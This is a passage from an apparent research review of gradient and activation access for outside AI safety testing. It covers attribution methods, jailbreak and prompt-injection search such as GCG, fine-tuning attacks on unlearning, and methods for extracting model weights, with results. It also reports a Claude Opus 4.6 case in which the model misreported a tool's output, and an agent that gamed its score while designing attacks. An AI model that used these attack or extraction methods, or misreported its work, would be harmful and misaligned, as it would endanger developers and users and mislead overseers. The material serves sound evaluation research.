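The correction nearly fixed the error on the name task in Llama but barely reduced it on facts, where it stayed at about half the range. In Pythia, the change was so large that a single correction more than doubled the error. Integrated gradients along the path from the old activation to the new one were about as accurate as the five-step correction in the smaller models, but would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of this comparison because it scores components at a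 different level of detail.

These errors can change which components a researcher examines. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Exact measurements can also correct the estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that on a given prompt the errors of many neurons have the same sign. They measured 256 neurons per layer exactly, used a sample of them to find the typical error, and shifted all the other estimates by that amount. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 of these neurons per layer, this lowered the error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact measurements alone. The correction also helped in a 32-billion-parameter model.

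Correcting estimates with errors learned from earlier prompts was less reliable. It cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79% for factual recall, but raised it by 52% for the name task in one model. Attribution patching is therefore a good way to decide what to test, but its estimates need spot checks before anyone uses them as findings.

### Attribution graphs

Even an accurate list of important neurons may explain little, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, worked instead with features, which are patterns of activation that more often match one recognisable concept. Their method has four steps:

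1. Train a transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's multilayer perceptron layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.
2. Build a simplified copy of the model for one prompt. The transcoder replaces the multilayer perceptron layers, the attention weights stay fixed at their values from the original run, and an error term makes up whatever the transcoder missed. On that prompt, the copy's output matches the original's exactly.
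3. Connect the features. The strength of a link is the first feature's activation multiplied by the gradient of the second feature's input with respect to it. The backward pass treats the fixed values as constants.
4. Remove weak features and links. The standard settings cut the number of features by about a factor of ten while losing 20% of the explained behaviour.

The result is an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. If a feature receives a total input of 5, its incoming links might be 3 from one earlier feature, 1.5 from a word and 0.5 from an error term. The links always add up exactly to the total, because everything between two features in the copy is linear. For the same reason, the gradients don't have the saturation problem of attribution patching. The graph may still misrepresent the original model, because the copy may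 not match it well.

Anthropic has used the method on its own frontier models. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a test in which a tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, which raised the possibility of a deliberate lie. The attribution graph, built with a relative of the transcoder, suggested instead that the model had already computed 491 while reading the problem, and that this result outweighed the one from the tool. Features for deception were also active after the model had written 491, and Anthropic concluded that the model recognised at that point that its report was misleading.

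This example shows what a graph can add, since the active features alone had suggested a different explanation. But Ameisen and colleagues treat graphs as hypotheses, which researchers should test by changing features in the original model. In their tests, a feature's influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching it off in the original model. The copy predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew over further layers. Without error terms or fixed attention, the copy of a small 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

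Some graphs omit the important part of the computation. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but left out how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on which positions the attention heads attended to, which the method had fixed in advance. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs. On a disguised request for malware, error terms made up almost all of the graph at the disguised words, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

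Error terms remain large in newer work. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 for its improved transcoder, up from 0.577 for a simpler design. The score is the share of the influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to the prompt through features, so about 38% still starts in error terms. Simplifying a graph enough for people to read it loses more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier work in which the feature circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that they accounted for all of the behaviour.

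Third parties can build attribution graphs for open-weight models with software that Anthropic's fellows released in May 2025. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, lists support for models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Third parties depend on the developer for graphs of a closed frontier model.

### Getting the same results without gradients

Researchers could get many of these results without gradients by changing the input or the activations and running the model again. The table compares how many passes through the model each method needs for one prompt, or for one pair of prompts in the case of patching.

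| Result | With gradients | Without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of each word in a 1,000-token prompt | One forward and one backward pass, or 20 to 300 of each for integrated gradients | 1,000 forward passes |
| Effect of each attention head in Llama 3.1-8B | Two forward passes and one backward pass | About 1,000 forward passes |
| Effect of each neuron at each token in Chinchilla | Two forward passes and one backward pass | 2.7 billion forward passes |
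| Links in an attribution graph | About one backward pass per feature | About one forward pass per feature |

Occlusion, the method in the first row, removes or masks each word in turn and measures the change in the probability of a fixed answer, so it requires neither gradients nor activations. On a prompt of a few hundred tokens, it can need less computation than integrated gradients. But it can miss words that have the same effect. If a message contains two insults and either would be enough for the top toxicity score, removing one doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives neither insult any credit. Integrated gradients would give each insult half the credit.

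For attention heads, activation patching is feasible and more accurate than the gradient estimate. It requires the researcher to replace activations as well as read them, which Bucknall and Trager class as modifying a model rather than inspecting it. Patching neurons in Chinchilla, however, would take 2.7 billion runs, or a month at a thousand runs a second. Kramár and colleagues tried to reduce the number of runs by patching random groups of components, or fixed blocks that they then searched more closely. These methods were more efficient than testing components one by one but less efficient than attribution patching.

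Attribution graphs depend less on gradients than their definition suggests. Because the simplified copy is linear between features, a researcher could change one feature slightly, run the copy forward and read off all its outgoing links exactly. This would take a similar number of passes to using gradients. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, limited each graph to its 7,500 most influential features. Training the transcoder requires gradients of the transcoder itself, but only activations from the original model. A developer might still hesitate to provide these activations, because training requires a very large number of them and produces an approximate copy of some of the model's layers.

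A researcher could also look at which features are active, without testing what caused the output. Anthropic did this when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in other languages. In one case, a feature for Russia became active early in a message about drinking vodka at three in the morning, long before the model replied in Russian. Researchers could see without gradients that the model was inferring the user's native language.

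Activity alone is a weaker guide to causes than gradients are. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) compared the two approaches at OpenAI on a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on false health information. There were about 2 million features, too many to test individually, so each method selected 100. One used gradients to find the features that most favoured 35 misaligned answers over aligned answers to the same prompts. The other chose the features whose activity differed most between this model and an aligned one. The researchers then strengthened or suppressed each selected feature and graded the new answers.

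More of the features chosen with gradients changed the model's behaviour than those chosen by the other method, and the average change was larger. The same was true for a second model, which too readily endorsed users' beliefs. One feature, associated with provocative language, came first in both cases. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of gradients, because the gradient method compared answers from a single model while the other method compared two models. Needing only one model is still a practical advantage for an auditor, who may have no aligned version to compare it with.

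## Gradients in adversarial testing

Attribution methods explain outputs that someone has already seen, but safety testers also have to find harmful outputs that nobody has seen yet. Ordinary test questions are a poor way to find them, because even a model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 won't stop a person who keeps rewording the request until it works. Testers therefore act as attackers and search for the worst case. They mostly look for jailbreaks, which are requests that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or web page.

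Adversarial testing can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Testers can't try every input, since there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, but gradients help them narrow the search.

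### Why text is harder to search than images

Pixel values can be changed by tiny amounts, so a tester can fool an image classifier by computing the input gradient and moving each value slightly in the direction that favours a wrong answer. Suppose an image has 150,000 values, each with a gradient entry of about 0.001 in size. Changing every value by 0.01 shifts the output by about 1.5, although each change contributes only about 0.00001. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple algorithms of this kind, which need little computation, broke the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than any human could.

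Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image can. A tester can follow the gradient through the space of embeddings, but will usually end up at a point that matches no word, and the nearest real word may have a different effect. A prompt also has far fewer parts to change than an image, and replacing a word is a large change, whose effect a gradient predicts less accurately. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried two earlier methods that searched in a continuous space. Neither method ever made either of two open-weight models produce the exact text the researchers had chosen.

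### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Zou and colleagues' own method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses only real tokens. The tester chooses a target output, such as an answer that begins by agreeing to the request, and uses a loss that measures how unlikely the model is to produce it. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the input gradient at every position the tester may change.
2. Use it to estimate how the loss would change if any other token took that position. As in attribution patching, the estimate is the change in the embedding multiplied by the gradient.
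3. Run the model forward on a sample of the most promising replacements to find their true losses.
4. Keep the best one and start again.

A toy classifier shows why the third step is necessary. Suppose it rates how trustworthy a restaurant review sounds, and represents each word by two numbers, warmth and detail:

score = 3 × warmth − warmth² + detail

Some warmth raises the score, but too much makes the review look fake. The review reads "The chips were fine", and "fine" has 0 warmth and 0 detail. The gradient at that point is (3, 1). A tester wants to raise the score by replacing "fine" with one of three words.

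| Word | Warmth, detail | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 3, 0 | +9 | 0 |
| crisp | 1, 2 | +5 | +4 |
| cold | −1, 1 | −2 | −3 |

The gradient ranks "perfect" first because it reflects only the slope at "fine", and the curve turns down later. But it correctly ranks "cold" last, so the tester runs the classifier on only the top two and finds that "crisp" is best. This saves only one run here, but in a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 positions to change, each round has two million possible replacements, and one backward pass ranks them all.

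Most of the computation goes into the forward passes, which Nasr and colleagues put at about 256,000 in a standard run. On Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, GCG produced the exact target text in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt, the best earlier method. AutoPrompt also ranked replacements by gradient, but it chose one position in advance each time instead of comparing them all. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded in 57% of cases and AutoPrompt in 3%. Zou and colleagues also searched for a single input that would work with 25 different harmful requests. When such an input was added to 100 new requests, it succeeded with 98% of them on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2.

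### Perturbing activations and fine-tuning the model

Testers with deeper access can avoid the difficulty of searching text by changing the model instead of the prompt. In an activation attack, they use a gradient to find a small change to the model's activations that brings out the unwanted behaviour. Activations are continuous, so the gradient search works much as it does for images. In a fine-tuning attack, they train the model briefly and check whether the behaviour returns.

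Users of a closed model can't alter its activations, and many can't fine-tune it either. Che and colleagues justify testing safeguards in these ways anyway by comparing the tests to building design, where engineers plan for loads several times greater than they expect. If a model's safeguards survive direct tampering, they should also survive clever prompts.

To test whether this holds, Che and colleagues made 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using eight "unlearning" methods to remove biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They attacked each version with five kinds of input search and six kinds of tampering, then measured its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of the removed knowledge. The original model scored 0.70, and guessing would score about 0.25. The table shows the best version from each of four unlearning methods.

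| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting had mostly hidden the knowledge, but a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the method had removed it. Tamper attack resistance held up best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. One step is unlikely to teach a model that much biology, so the knowledge was probably still in the model.

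Che and colleagues then asked whether tampering can show how much harm other attacks could bring out. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also ran an attack that it kept secret from the researchers outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 versions.

Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but the five exceptions show that it is not a guaranteed upper bound. The estimate can also be much too high. After representation rerouting, tampering raised the score to 0.66 while the best prompt reached 0.28, and nobody knows whether a better prompt would close that gap. Results were similar for nine other models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, but every model in the study was a version of the same Llama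 3 model.

Activation attacks were less severe, but their success correlated with that of the input attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst input attack modestly raised the correlation between forecast and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83.

A third party could run these fine-tuning attacks through a fine-tuning service without seeing any gradients, provided that the developer allowed harmful training data for the purpose. The study's strongest result therefore supports letting testers fine-tune closed models, but only weakly supports showing them gradients.

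### How gradient attacks compare with other attacks

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using four approaches. The first was GCG, a gradient attack. In the second, which used reinforcement learning, a language model proposed inputs and learned from their scores. In the third, a search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising inputs so far. In the fourth, more than 500 people wrote attacks in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

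| Attack | Information used | Defences attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradients | 1 | 96% success |
| Reinforcement learning | Outputs and token probabilities | 4 | 98 to 100% on three; over 80% accuracy at redirecting the model on the fourth |
| Search | Outputs, and confidence scores from filters | 8 | Over 90% on most, 71% on the most resistant |
| Human | Outputs | 8 | At least one person beat every challenge |

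The study directly compares a gradient attack with another approach only once. On a defence called RPO, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%, but one comparison is too little to show which is better in general. Nasr and colleagues left gradients out of the other tests because they considered gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable", and they recommended methods that work directly on text.

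They had more data on people and automated search, which were both tested on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison favours people because many of them tried each scenario, while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Outside testers can therefore find a great deal without access to a model's internals, especially in a large group.

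*Claudini*, published in March 2026, suggests that gradient attacks had been unreliable partly because people had not tuned them well. It gave AI agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 existing attack algorithms and a fixed computing budget, and asked them to write better algorithms. The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for unsafe content. On 40 requests the agents had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, their best algorithm got past the model 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best existing algorithm.

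The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The agents had developed their algorithms on smaller, unrelated models, to make them output random strings of tokens. One of these algorithms still succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. Most of the improvement came from combining and adjusting known techniques. Late in one run, the agent began to game its score, for example by starting from earlier solutions, but this did not help on new requests.

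All the algorithms the agents produced need gradients from the target, so a third party with gradient access could now run stronger tests without expertise in attack design. But *Claudini* doesn't show that gradients are necessary to break these models. Nasr and colleagues' search, which didn't use gradients, had already succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, although on a different task. Their attack had to make the model carry out an action, while the attacks in *Claudini* only had to make it print one word.

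### What gradients add for the same computing power

*Claudini* also compared existing algorithms at a fixed computing budget. Each algorithm had to make a model output ten random tokens, and its score was the average loss over five models (lower is better). The agents' best algorithms scored 1.85 and GCG scored 4.43. Four methods that don't use gradients scored between 10.5 and 15.7.

One of those four was RAILS, which changes tokens at random and keeps the version with the lowest loss. It scored 13.0, yet its developers had reported that it was about as good as GCG. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) compared GCG with the basic version of RAILS on Llama 2, using the same number of model evaluations for each. RAILS produced a jailbreak in 42% of cases and GCG in 45%, a difference within the margin of error.

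Both results could be right, because the tasks differ. Very few inputs will make a model output a given sequence of ten random tokens. A jailbreak can succeed in many ways, so a random search is more likely to find one. *Claudini* also removed the parts of each method that were designed for jailbreaks. If this explanation is correct, gradients help most when a tester is looking for something rare and specific.

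The full version of RAILS did much better, at 80%. It used a stricter loss, kept a varied set of candidates from throughout the search, and tried several of them at the end. But Nurlanov and colleagues did not give GCG the same additions, so the result shows that the additions help, not that random search beats gradients. RAILS also needs the model's logits, which few providers of closed models fully reveal.

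*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, May 2026) suggests that the gradient doesn't have to be exact. Its method skips the backward pass, estimates the input gradient from the model's activations with a simple linear formula, and uses the estimate in GCG to choose which replacements to check. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which each version found a jailbreak.

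| Model | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Chance could explain each of these differences, and where the attacks worked, the predicted version found about 2 to 2.4 times as many jailbreaks per second. A rough gradient can be enough, as in the restaurant example, because the forward passes correct a poor ranking as long as a good word is somewhere near the top. When Ciosek and colleagues changed embeddings directly, without this check, predicted gradients usually did worse. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of a one-step attack fell from 12.6% to 6.8%.

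This saves computing time but still requires access to the model's activations, and the researchers first had to fit the formula to real gradients from the same model. If a developer offered gradients for a limited period and activations afterwards, gradient attacks might therefore still be possible after gradient access ended.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed with Google's Gemini models that a fine-tuning service can also leak a usable substitute for the signal that attackers lack. Google restricted the service in April 2025.

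### Attacks that transfer from open-weight models

A tester without access to a closed model's gradients can run the search on an open-weight model and try the resulting inputs on the closed one. Zou and colleagues tested this approach in 2023, counting a request as successful if any of several inputs worked. The success rate was 87% on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. They suggested that the GPT models may have been easier targets because Vicuna, one of the open-weight models used in the search, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

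Later results are uneven. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with an improved gradient method, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models remained low. RAILS did better than GCG on all three closed models in Nurlanov and colleagues' tests.

| Closed model | GCG | RAILS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 12.5% | 51.2% |

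GCG uses gradients to rank tokens from one model's vocabulary, so it can't easily combine models that divide text into tokens differently. RAILS uses no gradients and only compares losses, so it can search for an input that works on several such models at once. An input that works on several models is more likely to work on another one too.

All of these targets are old models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG to find prompt injections that worked on a small Qwen3 model, then tried them on seven others. Roughly 25 to 36% still worked on larger models in the Qwen family. They mostly failed on models from other families, although one set succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that attacks transferred better from models with stronger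 safety training to models with weaker training than the reverse. If that pattern is general, open-weight models with weak safeguards will be poor sources of attacks on well-defended frontier models.

Attacks written as ordinary conversation may transfer between models better than strings found by gradient search. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) evolved such conversational attacks against a single open-weight model, and they succeeded at high rates on closed frontier models without adjustment. A tester can therefore learn something about a closed model from open-weight ones. But strings found by gradient search tend to exploit details of the model the search ran on, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that a search on the closed model would fail.

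### When inputs found by testers work on the public model

The same sensitivity to detail creates a danger when a developer does provide gradients. If testers search on the model that the public uses, the inputs they find are already fitted to it and don't have to transfer from another model. Anyone who obtained those inputs could try them in the public chat window. Some would fail because a public service may add its own instructions and filters, but filters offer limited protection. Nasr and colleagues' search beat three of the four filters they tested at least 90% of the time.

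The risk is harder to judge if the developer changes the model between testing and release. *Snare* (2026) found that inputs optimised on a base model stopped working altogether on versions adapted with LoRA. This suggests that a little extra training could make a leaked list useless. But the Qwen results show that some inputs still work despite much larger differences between models, and Labunets and colleagues found that their inputs carried over between Gemini models at fairly high rates. None of these experiments tested inputs from a privileged evaluation on the model the developer later released.

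The underlying weakness may remain even if the listed inputs stop working. Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke involved training a model on known attacks, and new attacks succeeded against them 96 to 100% of the time. In image models, training gave real robustness only when it generated fresh attacks throughout. Old inputs can also help someone create new ones. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on inputs that gradient searches had found for three open-weight models, then used it to attack other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

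A leak of attack inputs would add more harm if the model is hard to attack by other means. Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of only 13 queries to break Gemini 2.5 Pro without any defence, so a leaked list of inputs would have saved an attacker very little work. GPT-5 Mini was harder to break, and the search failed on a quarter of its scenarios. For a model that resists both people and automated search, inputs found with gradients might be the only ones that work. Those inputs would be the most useful to the developer and the most dangerous to leak, which is a reason to limit what testers can take away.

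## How gradients can be used to copy a model

Gradients depend on a model's weights, so a tester who collects enough gradients might be able to build a copy of the model, which researchers call model extraction. Some attackers try to recover the weights themselves, which would let them do anything the developer can do with the model, including training away its safeguards. Others only try to build a separate model that does the same tasks about as well, which is much easier.

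### Linear models

The simplest model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 4. The input gradient is then (2, −1, 4), so one gradient gives the user all three weights. A user who sees only outputs needs three queries, such as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and learns one weight from each.

Many models convert the sum into a probability p with the sigmoid function, which multiplies the gradient by p × (1 − p). If p is 0.8, the gradient in this example is (0.32, −0.16, 0.64), and dividing it by 0.16 gives the weights again. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) notes that for a model of this kind with 784 inputs, one per pixel of a small image of a handwritten digit, one gradient and its output replace 784 queries that return only outputs.

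### Two-layer networks

Milli and colleagues also proved that gradients can reveal a network with a layer of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive, but otherwise outputs zero. This rule is called ReLU. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds them up:

f(x) = w₁ × max(A₁ · x, 0) + … + w_h × max(A_h · x, 0)

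Here h is the number of hidden units, A₁ is the first unit's list of input weights and w₁ is its output weight. A unit contributes to the input gradient only while it is active, and its contribution is its input weights times its output weight. The gradient therefore stays constant until the input crosses a boundary where a unit switches on or off, then changes by exactly that unit's contribution.

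Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x) = 3 × max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(x₁ − 2x₂, 0)

A user keeps x₂ at 1 and varies x₁.

| Value of x₁ | Active units | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | None | (0, 0) |
| Between −1 and 2 | First | (3, 3) |
| Above 2 | Both | (2, 5) |

The jump at −1 is (3, 3), which is the first unit's contribution. The jump at 2 is (−1, 2), which is the second's.

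The user doesn't know where the boundaries are, but can find them by repeatedly halving the search range. The gradients at −5 and 5 differ, so there is a boundary between those points. The gradient at 0 also differs from the one at −5, so there is a boundary between −5 and 0. The user continues until the two points are so close that there is almost certainly only one boundary between them, then subtracts one gradient from the other.

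The jump doesn't show on which side of the boundary the unit is active. A unit that computed 3 × max(−x₁ − x₂, 0) would switch off at −1 and produce the same jump. To settle this, the algorithm requests the outputs at 2h more points and solves a set of linear equations. The resulting copy gives the same output as the original for every input.

Recovering a network with h hidden units takes on the order of h log h gradient queries, because each unit requires its own search and more units require finer searches. With d inputs, the network has dh + h weights. Each output is only one number, so a user without gradients needs on the order of dh queries. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights to recover.

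Gradients reduce the number of queries but not the amount of information the user has to collect. Each gradient contains d numbers, so h log h gradients contain about dh log h numbers. The same algorithm needs roughly that many outputs if it has to estimate the gradients. A cap on queries therefore protects a model much less if each query returns a gradient.

The proof makes several assumptions:

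- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Milli and colleagues left open whether the result extends to a third layer.
- The user can choose any real numbers as inputs and receives exact gradients and outputs.
- No unit's input weights are a combination of the other units' weights. This rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

### Experiments on image classifiers

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method that has no guarantee of success. They trained a new model to match both the outputs and the input gradients of the original. With a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries using outputs alone. For the same kind of network trained on small colour photographs, it needed 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 using outputs alone.

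The hundredfold saving in queries is again much smaller when measured by how many numbers the copier receives. Ten gradients for the digit images contain at least 7,840 numbers, while a thousand outputs contain 10,000 if each gives a probability for all ten digits. The saving in queries was also smaller for larger models. With VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper image classifiers, gradients cut the queries needed for 75% accuracy only tenfold. Gradients hardly helped when the copier used a ResNet-18 to imitate a VGG11.

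Gradients were especially useful to someone copying a model without suitable images. With random noise as the input, 10 gradient queries produced a digit classifier with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 output queries produced one with 71%. Copying worked practically as well with gradients from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly altered versions of an input.

These experiments measured how well the copy did its task, not whether it gave the same answers as the original or had the same weights. They used more realistic models than the two-layer proof did, but they are much weaker evidence about stealing weights.

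*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of a model's outputs, 13 of them on extraction. Its clearest evidence since 2018 comes from MEGEX, a method for copying an image classifier without its training data. MEGEX reached 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while a closely matched method without gradients needed 20 million. *SoK* concludes that raw gradients can act as "near-parameter oracles", but that the savings in queries can shrink as models become more complex. Processed gradients were less reliable. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped MEGEX on two simpler image datasets but less on a harder one. The review found few mature studies of text or language models, so the saving for a frontier model is unknown.

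### Estimating gradients from outputs

Users can sometimes estimate gradients even when they are withheld. If a user can change one input value by a tiny amount and see the exact output, the change in the output divided by the change in the input is approximately the gradient entry for that value. Estimating the full gradient takes about one query per input value, which is slow but possible.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) shows how to recover a model's weights from its outputs alone. The attack finds inputs at which exactly one hidden unit is about to switch on or off, then measures how the slope of the output changes there. Repeating the measurement along each input coordinate reveals that unit's weights. Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate what enters the second layer and attack that layer in the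 same way.

The attack extracted a digit classifier with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. The attack also worked on a few deeper networks, the largest of which had about 4,000 weights. The attacker had to know the architecture, be able to submit any real-valued input, and receive outputs calculated with 64-bit precision. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), a later attack of this kind extracted a ReLU network with 1.2 million weights.

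Language models are harder targets. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, list five reasons why the ReLU attacks did not scale to them:

- Their inputs are tokens, so a user can't change one by a tiny amount.
- They don't use ReLU.
- They contain attention, normalisation and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output.
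- They are far larger than any network that had been extracted.
- They return outputs with limited precision.

Researchers have since overcome several of these obstacles for a small part of a model. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered all the effective weights of one transformer block, the unit that a language model repeats dozens of times. Their largest block had about a million weights and included attention, normalisation, residual connections and a modern alternative to ReLU. At the 16-bit precision common in real models, the copy's output was still within 1% of the original's.

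The attack by Zheng and colleagues needed no gradients from the target, but it required feeding chosen vectors directly into the block and reading the output vector. Users of a closed model can do neither. The block also had random rather than trained weights and no information about token order. In November 2026, a separate team extracted small models with several layers, but needed very high precision and more of the model's internal values. Much of this work appeared within one year, and Zheng and colleagues disclose a substantial AI contribution to theirs, so the remaining obstacles may not last.

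### The final layer of production models

Only one of these attacks, by Carlini and colleagues in 2024, has recovered weights from a deployed language model. It works backwards from the model's output. A language model's final layer multiplies a short list of activations by a weight matrix to produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, this layer turns 4,096 activations into 32,000 logits.

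Because the logits come from so few activations, they can't vary freely. If there were only two activations, every list of logits would be a mixture of the same two lists, and an attacker who collected three lists could construct the third from the first two. With 4,096 activations, the attacker could construct the 4,097th list from the first 4,096. The attacker can therefore find the number of activations by collecting logits for different prompts until new lists can be constructed from the earlier ones.

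The same data reveal the weight matrix only partly. The attacker recovers W × G, where W is the true matrix and G is an unknown square matrix, because a different weight matrix with correspondingly different activations would produce exactly the same logits. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that limits G to a rotation or reflection, using the fact that the model's last normalisation step puts the activations on a sphere.

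OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not the full list of logits, but it let users make chosen tokens more likely. Carlini and colleagues used this to raise four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with the same reference token, and worked out their logits from the differences. Recovering the final layer cost about $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they paid $200 to find the number of activations and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost up to $2,000. They had OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs afterwards.

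The final layer is a small part of a model. In the LLaMA example, it has 131 million weights, about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

### What parameter gradients would add

None of these attacks used parameter gradients, which contain much more direct information about the weights. The final layer shows why. For the loss on a single token, each row of that layer's gradient is the list of activations multiplied by one number:

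- For a wrong token, the number is the probability that the model gave it.
- For the correct token, it is that probability minus one.

Suppose the model gave a wrong token a probability of 0.2, and the token's row in the gradient is (0.6, −0.2). Dividing by 0.2 gives the activations, (3, −1). The user now knows both the activations and the resulting log-probabilities, so the unknown matrix G is no longer a problem. In the LLaMA example, data from 4,096 suitable tokens would be enough to solve for the final layer, apart from a shift that doesn't affect the model's probabilities.

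The gradients for earlier layers come from multiplying input activations by output rates, which is the structure that EK-FAC exploits. In a simple stack of layers, the gradients of two neighbouring layers would reveal the first layer's inputs and outputs, apart from their overall scale. Each prompt would therefore give the user equations for that layer's weights. In a real language model, attention mixes information from several tokens, and residual connections and normalisation complicate the equations. This makes an attack harder, but it is not a strong reason to think that full parameter gradients are safe to release.

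Activations can reveal as much as gradients. A user who can read the exact values that enter and leave a weight matrix of width 10,000 could solve for its weights with data from 10,000 suitable tokens. Withholding gradients therefore doesn't protect those weights if the developer shows these activations.

### How much data would have to leave

To copy all of a model's weights, someone has to obtain at least as much information as the weights contain. For the trillion-parameter model in the first section, this is about two terabytes, the same as one full parameter gradient, although weights stored at lower precision would take up less. The input gradient for a 1,000-token prompt is 20 megabytes, a hundred-thousandth of the two terabytes, and a 1,000-token answer is about 2 kilobytes, a billionth.

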